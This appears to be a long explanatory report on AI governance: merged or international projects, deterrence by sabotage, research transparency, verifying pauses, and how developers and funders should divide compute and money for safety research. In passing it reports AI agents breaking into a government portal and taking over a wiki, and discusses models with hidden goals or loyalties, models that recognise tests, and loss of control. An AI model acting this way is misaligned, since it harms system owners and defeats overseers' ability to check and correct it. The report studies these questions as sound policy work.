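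Suppose, again with invented numbers, that merging developers into one project cut the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from 20% to 14% but raised the chance that a small group would seize power from 3% to 10%. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the merger would do slightly more harm than good. A law that limited the pace of every American company might cut the misalignment risk only to 16%, but if it left the risk of a power grab at 3%, it would be a much better choice. The case for a single project is therefore strongest if such a law would fail, for example because regulators couldn't keep up with several companies at once.

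The Chinese government could see a purely American project as a bid for dominance. An international project would ease that concern and be harder for a single leader to capture. But its members would have to agree on who controlled the systems and what to do with them, and a project that left out China would still have a rival.

### Mutual deterrence

Even without a treaty, countries might hold back from racing to build the most powerful AI if they could sabotage each other's projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed close to an AI system that would give it overwhelming power, a rival could sabotage the project, for instance with a cyberattack. Expecting this, neither country would try to build such a system. Hendrycks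 and his co-authors deny that they are advocating attacks. They think such a standoff may soon exist, and want governments to make it stable.

Deterrence could reduce both the pressure to race and the risk that one country dominates the rest. It needs much less trust than a joint project, so it might be available when talks have failed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers it promising for these reasons but doubts that it could halt AI progress permanently. It might temporarily hold back the most advanced systems while less conspicuous research continued.

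Deterrence by sabotage would also raise the risk of war. If there were a 2% chance each year that an act of sabotage would start a serious conflict, the chance over ten years would be about 18%. The threat of sabotage also works only while projects remain vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Many of the defences that keep spies out would also keep saboteurs out, so a government may have to choose between protecting its lead from theft and leaving its project vulnerable enough that rivals believe they can stop it.

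A rival would also need to know when to act. Satellites could count the missiles that Cold War treaties limited, but The New Indian Express notes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Countries that can't see what their rivals are doing might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

### Publishing the research

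In Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposes "total research transparency", under which the public could see nearly all the code, experiments and training methods of every frontier developer. Anyone could pay to run experiments on the latest systems. The finished models and customers' data would stay secured inside the data centres. To slow theft, outgoing information would be limited to about one megabyte a second, so copying a two-terabyte model would take more than three weeks.

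Publishing discoveries would remove much of the reason to race, because a company couldn't keep them to itself. For example, a company might hesitate to develop systems whose reasoning humans can't read, but do it anyway for fear that a rival will do it first. If everyone could see that no rival was trying, and would immediately share in any benefit if one did, the company would have little to gain by going ahead.

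In Gan's model of competing companies, publishing every finding immediately would work as well as the common rule that cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. The three companies would choose to take 69 months instead of 18 to go from automating AI engineering to surpassing the best human scientists. But any delay in publishing would bring back some of the race, and the model leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the findings.

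Openness would also make regulation easier. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR employee describes spending months on a report about the risk of AI companies losing control of their systems. Her team had to decide in advance what to ask, and the companies could redact their answers. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. With total transparency, outsiders could look for problems nobody had thought to ask about, including hidden loyalties that a company or government had trained into a model.

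The METR employee says this approach would nearly wipe out the companies' hugely valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project sees some benefit in that, because it wants other companies and countries to catch up so that no small group controls the best systems.

Secret projects would benefit as well. The AI Futures Project very roughly guesses that about 67% of new algorithms would leak to them under total transparency, about 47% if researchers worked inside a secure boundary and only filtered reports came out, and about 14% under the strictest secrecy. It still prefers full publication because it considers bad regulation a bigger danger than secret projects. That ranking depends on the rest of Plan A working. If nothing limited the pace of AI, publishing everything would mainly help followers move faster, and a country that published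 alone would give away its lead without getting any restraint in return.

### How long an agreement can last

In a paper on agreements between countries, Gan examines when two rivals would both keep to a pause. Each gains from the lower risk but is tempted to advance in secret. Inspections can deter cheating if they find it early enough for the other side to respond. The pause can hold as long as the necessary inspections cost no more than either side gains from cooperating.

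Countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project would need less time each month to reach the frozen frontier. In the main example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start but only 5.7 months two years later. Adequate inspections cost more than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

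| Conditions | How long cooperation remains possible |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both sides do matching, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Not at all |

Plan A would pause AI at the level of top experts for five years, longer than any of these changes would allow alone. Gan's figures rest on assumed costs and benefits for each country, so the exact dates mean little. The mechanism is more useful because it suggests that a pause would last longer if it also limited the supply of chips, and that advocates for a deal should fund cheaper inspections before the pause begins.

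It also shows a problem for people who want China to catch up. Deterring a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Publishing everything would make monitoring much easier, but it would also bring rivals closer together, and closer rivals need more monitoring. It would prolong an agreement only if the first effect were larger.

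### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments have no leading AI company to slow down, merge or open up. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, asks whether they can have a say if the United States and China set the pace. Even a rich region can be in a weak position. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) report in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing power and that its companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. They fear that Europe will have to choose between depending on foreign AI and becoming marginal, and they judge that its main sources of leverage give it limited influence.

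Countries that supply something the leaders need have the most influence. Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make advanced chips or the machines and materials used to produce them. Amodei's coalition can't deny chips to China without these countries' help, and Plan A would eventually include every country that controls an important part of the supply chain. Such a country could set safety conditions for its cooperation, such as inspections of the data centres that receive its chips. Making this demand would be risky for a government that relies on American military protection, and the demand would be more credible if several suppliers made it together.

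Other countries can still affect what AI companies do on their territory. In 2026, OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal for health statistics and took over a German software wiki. Governments whose systems are attacked have good reason to demand evidence from the company responsible, and what they learn could help every country considering limits on AI.

Middle-sized countries can also pay for things that the two leading powers neglect or wouldn't trust each other to build, as Canada and Germany are already doing with LawZero. Monitoring equipment for data centres may be an even better fit, because Washington and Beijing would each have reason to suspect a device designed by the other. A middle-sized country could develop and test one for far less than the cost of a frontier AI company, and have it ready if the two governments ever wanted a deal.

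## How should a developer divide its computing power?

Each frontier developer has to divide its chips among three uses. Serving customers means running finished models to answer questions, write code and do other work. Capability research means training stronger models and testing better methods. Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm, and some of it needs a lot of computing power, such as running experiments on large models or monitoring AI agents. A chip can do only one of these jobs at a time, so a developer that wants more safety research this month has to serve its customers less or slow its capability research.

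### What developers do now

No developer publishes full accounts of how it uses its chips. The best figures come from Anthropic's October 2026 registration statement, a document US companies publish before selling shares to the public. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates from it that serving paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's spending on computing power in 2025, and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users of Claude.

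These shares differ between companies and change quickly. Gan cites Epoch AI estimates that research and development used about three quarters of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024 and about half in 2025.

Much less is known about safety research. Anthropic estimates that safety research received about 6% of the company's research computing in one week of 2026. Even if research used all the computing power that didn't serve paying customers, safety's share of Anthropic's total would be only about 4%. The estimate is weak because it covers a single week, which one large training run could make unusual. It also relies on best-effort labels for each job, although a lot of research improves both safety and capability. Anthropic manages its chips as one pool and doesn't normally assess their use job by job, so it has no regular records to check the labels against.

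The 6% figure was part of a wider effort to measure the pace of AI development. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* describes three measurements that Anthropic wants other developers to adopt, including how much computing power goes to AI research. If several companies published the safety share for the same weeks, using the same labels, outsiders could at least compare the figures.

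Paper counts are a poor substitute for data on how developers divide their computing power. After *how much of ai labs research is safety* counted papers in January 2026, a commenter objected that companies publish little of their capability research on language models. That can make their safety share look larger. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of unrelated science, which makes its safety share look smaller.

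### Targets and what they would change

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

Even a company that kept such a promise might devote little of its computing power to safety by the end, because the promise was for a share of a fixed amount. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be just over 1% of the total four years later. A target works better if it is a share of the computing power the developer has at the time.

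In 2024, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called in the journal *Science* for companies to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. But this target is for spending, so a company could meet it by hiring people and still give them few chips. It also covers more than misalignment.

Other proposals would limit capability research directly. Rodriguez and Cox mention a rule that developers use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research. This wouldn't guarantee any safety research, since a company could use the whole 20% for capability research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes reserving at least 70% for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results the company publishes, which would leave at most 5% for capability research.

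The table applies these targets to a developer that starts with the split Gan assumes.

| Split | Customers | Safety research | Capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| A third of research on safety | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| 80/20 rule | 80% | 20% shared with capability research | 20% shared with safety research |
| AI Futures Project | 70% | 25% | 5% |

All the targets would shift chips away from capability research. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, the share of computing power used to serve customers would rise by 25 percentage points, so companies could earn more while their models improved more slowly. Companies might therefore accept the rule more readily, at least until customers expected better models.

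Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, take a more conditional approach in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026). They define "pacing" as moving resources away from dangerous kinds of automated AI research once that research passes a threshold. The resources would instead be used to serve customers and develop new applications, make AI models safer, or make society more resilient.

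The Institute for Progress proposes no fixed shares, and thinks AI could improve much faster than it does today. Its approach suits people who doubt that automated research will be dangerous, because nothing changes unless a company crosses a threshold. But somebody has to set that threshold and notice in time when a company crosses it. If progress is very fast, that may be harder than enforcing a fixed share from the start.

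### Progress, knowledge and danger

None of these proposals explains why its shares are the right ones. Gan's paper is the most detailed attempt to work out who should give up chips for safety, and when. It follows one developer from when AI can fully automate coding to when AI outperforms top experts at nearly all intellectual work, which takes 18 months at full speed.

Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. Its speed is:

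dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

Here K is the developer's total computing power, which doubles every six months, and x is the share used for capability research. The term φ(F) measures how productive research is with a model of capability F, and rises tenfold by the end because better models do research faster.

Because of the square root, halving x cuts the speed of research by about 29%, so the developer finishes in month 22 instead of month 18. The delay would be 7.5 months if computing power did not grow. The actual delay is shorter because a slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

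Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = σ × [½ + ½ × √(s/5%)]

The share of computing power for safety research is s, and σ is 0.086 a month. Half of the learning at the starting point needs no dedicated computing power, because developers also learn from studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns to dedicated computing power, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

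The danger at any moment is the hazard, λ:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the danger that a model of that capability might act against its developer's intentions over another month. The second term is the danger of making models more capable, since each new training run could go wrong. Knowledge reduces both terms, and adding 0.69 to S halves them. That increase takes about eight months of safety research at the starting share.

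Adding up λ over the whole period gives the total hazard, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan defines catastrophe as a permanent loss of human control over AI.

Slowing capability research has two opposite effects on H. The developer has more knowledge by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it spends more months at that level. With Gan's figures, the extra knowledge has the larger effect. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive, a slower pace would increase the danger unless the developer also put more chips into safety.

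### Taking chips from customers

At the starting split of 45% for customers, 5% for safety and 50% for capability research, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan supposes that a regulator will let customers lose up to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. A service's value rises with the square root of the computing power behind it, so the developer can take more than a fifth of the chips that serve customers without exceeding this limit.

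If the developer takes the same share throughout, the customers' share falls to 35.2% and the safety share rises to 14.8%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%, and no new capability is delayed. Nearly tripling the safety share speeds up learning by only about 36%, but the extra knowledge makes every later month less dangerous.

Varying safety's share of chips over time improves the result without leaving customers worse off. In the best schedule Gan found, safety starts with more than a third of all chips and is down to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. This cuts the chance of catastrophe to 51%. A simpler schedule gives safety about 26% until capability is 30% of the way to its endpoint, then 5% afterwards. It does almost as well, with a 52% chance of catastrophe.

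Safety research does more good when done early, because its results reduce all the danger still to come. It also takes less away from customers, since the models are weaker and the developer has fewer chips. Starting early matters more here than whether the computing power comes from customer services or capability research. Under the same limit on lost services, letting the developer also cut capability research improves the best schedule by less than one percentage point.

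The advantage of starting early is uncertain. In Gan's main example, better models make capability research ten times as productive by the end of the period, but a month of safety research teaches the developer as much at the beginning as at the end. The AI Futures Project expects late months to be much more valuable because smarter AI systems can help with alignment. It criticises fixed shares of computing power because most of the extra time they provide comes too early.

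In Gan's model, the share of computing power for safety research should fall throughout relative to the share for customers, unless safety research becomes more than about three times as productive by the end. A larger increase in productivity could reverse this, but only if productivity rose faster than the remaining danger fell. If AI speeds up safety research nearly as much as capability research, the case for committing most of the chips early becomes much weaker.

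### When capability research should pay

The developer could instead take chips from capability research. Moving a percentage point of computing power from there to safety adds as much safety research as moving one from customers, but it also delays the end of the period by about three days. The delay gives all safety research more time, so this reduces the total hazard 25% more than taking the point from customers would.

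Customers still lose out from the delay because better models arrive later. They may also have to wait for more chips. Gan assumes that once AI outperforms top experts, the developer no longer needs capability research, which frees half of its computing power. If customers can use the freed chips immediately, they lose a lot with every month of delay. But chips in a data centre built for training may be poorly suited to serving customers, in which case customers lose much less from the delay.

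The table compares the two sources, starting from the split that gives safety 14.8%. The figures for taking a percentage point from customers are set at 100.

| Source of the extra point | Cut in hazard | Cost to customers | Cut for the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the freed chips | 125 | 168 | 74 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of them | 125 | 94 | 133 |

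If customers would have more than 63.5% of all computing power once capability research ends, the developer loses less by taking the next chips for safety from them now. Below that share, it loses less by slowing capability research. Customers would have 95% if they received every chip freed when capability research ends, so in that case the chips for safety should come from them. If they received none, they would stay at 45%, and capability research should give up chips too.

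In that second case, the best fixed split is about 41% for capability research, 14% for safety and 45% for customers. It reduces the chance of catastrophe to 55%, compared with 58% when the computing power for safety comes only from the customers' share, and delays reaching the final level of capability by just over a month.

### What Anthropic's accounts suggest

The answer also depends on capability research's current share of computing power. Taking one percentage point from a large share slows research proportionally less than taking it from a small one. Gan finds that if the share is above 64%, taking that point should be worthwhile even if customers could later use every freed chip.

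Anthropic seems to be in this position, because at least 73% of its computing budget in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan therefore concludes that Anthropic should get extra computing power for safety by slowing capability research. The equivalent figure for 2025 was at least 62%, slightly below the point where this conclusion changes.

The 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety research. If these made up more than 9 percentage points, capability research might have less than 64%. The 73% is also a share of spending, and a dollar doesn't always buy the same amount of computing. OpenAI's share of about half in 2025 was well below 64%, so for OpenAI the answer would depend on how many freed chips its customers could use.

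Two other reasons suggest that Anthropic's research should be worthwhile. In its registration statement, Anthropic says that demand for computing has historically exceeded what it had available, so customers already get less than they want. By keeping chips for research instead of selling more services, Anthropic shows that it values research more than the revenue it gives up. Part of that value is staying ahead of rivals, which does not reduce the risk to everyone else.

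The other reason is how customers respond to prices. Gan's square root implies that a 10% price cut would increase use by about 20%. Short-run studies of language models find an increase only slightly above 10%, which suggests that the value of extra computing falls off much faster than Gan assumes. If so, once customers have lost some chips, each further chip taken would be a large loss to them, and capability research should be worthwhile in almost any circumstances. This evidence isn't decisive, because customers may respond more strongly over several years as they find new uses for AI, but it supports the same conclusion as Anthropic's accounts.

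### Assumed risks and reversed answers

The 75% chance of catastrophe is an assumption that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which said it was highly uncertain and gave the numbers as an illustration. The project also guessed that good regulation could reduce the risk to around 40%. Gan treats that guess as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and uses it to set how productive safety research is in the model. If such a pause reduced the risk only to 50%, the best schedule paid for by customers would leave a 58% chance of catastrophe instead of 51%.

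Starting from a lower risk gives much lower figures throughout, assuming that the pause would reduce the hazard in the same proportion:

| Full speed | Fixed share taken from customers | Best schedule taken from customers |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 58% | 51% |
| 25% | 16% | 14% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 3.1% | 2.6% |

The starting risk doesn't affect who should make the sacrifice, because the break-even point is 63.5% in every row. Someone who thinks a starting risk of 75% is absurdly high can therefore still use the break-even point. They may reasonably doubt, though, that cutting the risk from 5% to 2.6% is worth losing 11.5% of customers' services.

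Gan also assumes that the danger ends when AI reaches the top-expert level, perhaps because controllable systems can then align their successors. If the monthly danger instead continued from its final level, falling only as knowledge grew, the risk of catastrophe would be over 99% even with the larger safety share. Changing this assumption barely affects where the extra computing power for safety should come from. But because it changes the risk so much, the model is a poor guide to how much a larger safety share would reduce that risk.

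Changing other assumptions can reverse the choice between the two sources. The next table shows how far each assumption would have to change. A dash means Gan reports no change of that kind that would produce the answer.

| Assumption and its main value | Capability research should pay even if customers can use all the freed chips | Customers should pay even if they can use none |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research's current share (50%) | Above 64% | Below 42% |
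| Power linking computing to research speed (0.5) | Below 0.31 | Above 0.85 |
| Power linking computing to value for customers (0.5) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Services that customers may lose (11.5%) | Above 30% | – |
| Safety learning that needs no dedicated computing (50%) | 90% | – |
| Productivity of safety research (100%) | – | Below 14% |

Several of these values are plausible. Gan assumes that halving the chips for capability research would slow it by 29%, but nobody knows whether that is right. The slowdown could be much smaller because researchers would drop their least useful experiments. If it is less than about a fifth, the cut should be worthwhile.

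The fourth row matters for anyone willing to accept a large sacrifice. Each chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last, so eventually slowing research does less harm than taking more chips. If customers could lose 69% of their services, the best schedule that didn't cut capability research would have a 30% chance of catastrophe. Cutting research as well would lower that to 21%, with a delay of less than three months.

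Gan also simplifies by modeling a single regulated developer. Instead of modeling how rivals respond, Gan forbids any capability from arriving more than 12 months late. The AI Futures Project assumes that devoting 25% to safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% for capability research, making the effective total about 10%. By Gan's formula, the 18 months would then become about 28, which would use most of the 12-month allowance. The 80/20 rule would add between five and six months even if the company used the whole 20% for capabilities. Both rules depend on a long enough lead over rivals, whereas taking chips from customers uses up none of that lead.

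### Fixing shares in advance

A regulator would probably have to set the shares before knowing how well safety research works. Gan therefore tests fixed rules under 13 sets of assumptions. In some, safety research is much less productive. In others, its results lose value as models improve, or the danger continues after the period ends. For each set, Gan compares a rule chosen in advance with the best rule for someone who knew those assumptions were true.

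The fixed rule usually does almost as well as the informed one. In the ten sets where safety research doesn't also improve capabilities, it is never more than 0.28 percentage points worse. The risk is much higher when safety research is weak, but the same shares are still close to the best available.

A fixed rule for dividing computing power can leave the chance of catastrophe higher than necessary if it ignores spillover, the capability progress that comes from safety research. Suppose each chip used for safety research advances capability a fifth as much as a chip used for capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes this ratio, although nobody seems to have measured it. Under a fixed rule with 50% for capability research and 14.5% for safety, spillover raises the chance of catastrophe only from 58.1% to 58.7%. But a regulator who knew about the spillover could have chosen different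 shares and reduced the chance to about 53%.

The fixed rule does badly because it protects customers more than it needs to. With spillover, safety research makes better models arrive sooner, so customers lose less than the regulator expected. A regulator who knew this would put more chips into safety until customers lost the full 11.5%. One who didn't know would have to keep the safety share smaller, because without spillover the larger share would take too much from customers.

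In Gan's tests, knowing whether a company's safety research also improves its models (spillover) removes the worst-case loss of 5.9 percentage points, while knowing whether that research is unproductive doesn't reduce the loss at all. A regulator with a small budget for measurement should therefore measure spillover first.

### What an auditor would have to measure

Gan lists four things an auditor would need to measure, some much harder than others. The first is how much computing power goes to research. Cloud providers can already tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, so an auditor should be able to get a rough figure.

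The second is how much computing power customers use and how much stands idle, since idle chips don't serve customers. A company could try to disguise research as customer service, for example by selling computing power to an outside firm that generates training data and then buying the data. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy such data or to train on their customers' data, and would give auditors the same access as a privileged employee so they could check compliance.

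Capability progress comes third, and outsiders have begun to measure it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic let METR see test scores for unreleased models and interview its researchers. METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic redacted much of the report, partly to keep rivals from using it to speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

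The last measure is how much each kind of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody knows how to quantify. A developer can count its safety papers or the acts of sabotage its monitoring system catches in a test, but neither count shows how much the chance of losing control has fallen.

An auditor would also have to separate safety research from capability research, which is difficult because many projects are both. The AI Futures Project would largely avoid this problem by requiring companies to publish the code and results of any work they count towards the safety minimum. A company would then gain little by using chips counted towards the minimum to improve its models, as with the research transparency in Plan A.

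Publication has drawbacks, however. To keep details from leaking, researchers might avoid testing the company's newest methods, which could make the safety research less useful. Genuine safety research would still have spillover, and publication would extend it to every rival. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a minimum of about 5%, low enough that diverting all of it to capabilities would do little harm. Regulators would raise the minimum to about 25% once the system seemed to work.

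The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 doesn't require any of these measurements. The six signatories, including Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed to let outside auditors check their safety controls, such as monitoring whether models break into other systems. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) quotes President Trump calling the one-page agreement "morally binding", but the agreement doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies don't have to use the same auditor or testing method.

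The accord also sets no minimum for safety research and leaves open whether the chips for it should come from serving customers or from capability research. A company could therefore pass every audit while using only 1% of its computing power for safety. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, and the text allows that Congress might later make the commitments law. If companies agreed on a definition of safety computing and all reported their shares for the same period, legislators would have a basis for setting a minimum, and this would require little new technology.

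## Should resources be spent now or later?

A funder who saves money this year can invest it and pay for more work later, when people will also know more about the systems they are trying to make safe. But advanced AI may arrive before the funder spends the money. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord set out the main considerations for when people should do this work, and most of them apply to money too.

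The main reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years making AI safer may find that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. Nearsightedness affected much early theoretical work on AI safety, because researchers did it before anyone knew the leading systems would be large neural networks.

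Other considerations favor spending early. Changing a field's direction does more good the sooner it happens, and new skills are useful for longer if people learn them early. Growth also compounds, and Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to go through many stages in order, though he was least certain how much this mattered.

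Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on direction, training and growth, and leave most research on specific dangers until later. He thought specific research in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. He relied on a survey in which AI experts' median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. If such AI arrives in 2030, the same reasoning now favours direct work, because a student who starts a four-year doctorate in 2027 would finish too late. Short training for experienced engineers could still be worthwhile.

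### Research that can't be hurried

Nate Soares of MIRI gives much more importance to the need to do some research in sequence. In *a note about differential technological development* (2022), he imagines that aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 are for five-year projects that many people can work on at once, and 100 are for four projects that each take 25 years, however many people join. If advanced AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Research that brings it two years closer makes success impossible, even if that research also completes all 900 researcher-years of the other work.

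On this view, a project can do harm even if it advances safety research much more than capability research. Soares thinks that the work of observing how AI systems behave is fairly easy to divide among many people, but that work that needs new concepts is much harder to divide and may even have to wait for a new generation of researchers.

Readers objected that Soares's examples of slow work were all mathematical or theoretical, whereas adding people can greatly speed up engineering, as it does in wartime. Another reader suggested that a complete theory may not be needed, because a practical craft of alignment might be good enough for human-level AI, which could then help to align its successors. A defender of Soares replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem because nobody knows what solving it would involve, even in principle.

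Funders who agree with Soares should start slow projects early. But if they expect advanced AI in five years, a 25-year project is useful only if something delays AI or greatly speeds up the project. They might therefore do more good by funding efforts to delay AI than by funding the research.

### How fast to spend a fund

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculate how quickly a funder should spend. They imagine one funder who controls all the money for AI safety, which they put at $4 billion. The funder can invest it, pay for research, or pay for influence over AI developers. With Cook's best guesses, the three stocks change as follows:

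Money: dM/dt = rM − x − y

Research: dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R

Influence: dI/dt = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Here x is yearly spending on research and y is yearly spending on influence. The return on savings, r, starts at 20% and falls towards 8.5%. Returns on spending diminish because the exponents are small, so doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research. Research loses 3% of its value each year. Influence loses half its value in under three years, for instance because the companies the funder can influence fall behind. Influence also becomes more expensive as others compete for it, which lowers c.

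Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, S. If advanced AI arrives at time t, the chance that it goes well is:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(S − S₀)))

This curve is S-shaped, like one of Kitcher's. The constants k and S₀ depend on how hard the problem is. The funder chooses the spending that maximises Q averaged over all possible arrival dates, with a discount of 2% a year to account for the risk of other catastrophes that would make the work useless.

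The table shows roughly what share of the fund the best schedule spends each year from 2022 to 2030. (Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures for the hard problem in different places.)

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Their estimate of actual spending in 2022 was at most 3%. For a medium problem, the best schedule raises the chance of success by about 39% over a constant 4% rate if the median date is 2030, and by about 15% if it is 2040. (These are relative increases, not percentage points.)

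An earlier arrival of advanced AI always favours faster spending, but the effect of the safety problem's difficulty depends on the arrival date. If the problem is hard and advanced AI will arrive soon, the funder has to spend heavily at once. If there is more time, the funder can save until it has enough to reach the level of spending where extra money helps most.

Uncertainty makes the advice less extreme. When Cook allowed nearly all the inputs to vary, the best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. A simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* never gives a rate above 5%, even if advanced AI arrives early. Part of the difference may be that money left over after advanced AI arrives still has value in the simpler model, whereas Cook and Corlouer treat it as worthless.

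Cook says he thought about some of the inputs for only about five minutes. The model also leaves out research that others fund, any delay the funder's influence might achieve, and most of the help AI might give. The $4 billion was another weak point, because it was a share of $32.3 billion in wealth, more than half of which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed the next month. The risk of losing savings is another reason to spend early.

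The rates are still a useful comparison. The OpenAI Foundation's recent commitments are about 0.6% of its holdings, far below every rate in the table. However, the foundation is so large that it would reach diminishing returns sooner, and it can't quickly sell all its shares.

Saving everything for a final rush would also be wasteful. Spending ten times as much in one year buys only twice as much research, by Cook's estimate of diminishing returns. Spreading the same money over ten years would buy about five times as much as spending it all in one, ignoring interest and lost value. Keeping some savings is still valuable if the funder gets a clear warning. In one test, the funder learned the arrival date of advanced AI six months ahead and could spend a tenth of its money in that time, which raised the chance of success by 36% in relative terms.

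### Leaving the work to AI

The strongest argument for waiting is that AI may soon do most of the safety research, as the leading companies plan. Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, set out what this plan requires in *The Checklist* (2024). He describes the plan as making the AI systems "do our homework", which would start once AI can replace people in any remote job.

People who expect AI to do the later research still have a lot to do now, because much of the preparation has to come first and some of it takes years. Developers need to train the early systems well enough to get useful research from them, and build safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if the systems tried to cause it. They also need tests that a model can't pass by recognising that it is being tested, and security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing the model.

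Bowman thinks the early systems can be slightly unreliable because people would not trust them with the most important decisions and would probably catch bad behaviour in time. But the work they help with must succeed almost completely. Before AI becomes broadly superhuman, developers must solve the core problems of alignment or find another way to rule out a catastrophic loss of control. Success is hard to confirm when the AI that did the research also helps people judge it.

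The plan also needs enough time between when AI can help and when it becomes superhuman. Bowman expected this period to begin gradually and perhaps end abruptly, when AI research starts to accelerate itself.

AI would also speed up capability research. If it doubled the pace of both safety and capability research, developers would reach superhuman AI in half the time, having done the same amount of safety research as they would have without AI assistance. If capability research ran twice as fast and safety research only 1.5 times as fast, they would have done a quarter less. AI assistance therefore reduces risk only if it helps safety research more than capability research, or if developers hold back capabilities and reserve enough computing power for safety.

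Even then, having many AI researchers is different from having fast ones. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that doubling research resources doesn't necessarily double progress, because two teams may discover the same thing. A million copies of an AI could quickly finish Soares's 900 years of divisible work. But to finish his 25-year projects in one year, the copies would have to work through the steps 25 times as fast as people do.

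Bostrom (2026) also sees value in having time late in AI development. He considers what would be best for people's own lives and finds that, for many sets of assumptions, they should want developers to reach human-level AI quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Reaching human-level AI quickly would leave even less time for Soares's slow projects, so the plan suits people who expect the most useful safety research to come late.

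### How much AI speeds up research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the best evidence on this, found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause it.

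The estimate depends on how METR measured progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Anthropic's redactions also make the estimate hard to check, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much".

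METR measured progress on tasks whose results are easy to check, but the results of safety research are often hard to check. Confirming that a model has no hidden goals, for example, is much harder than timing a new training method to see if it is faster. AI could therefore be speeding up capability research much more than the hardest safety research, in which case waiting for its help would be a mistake.

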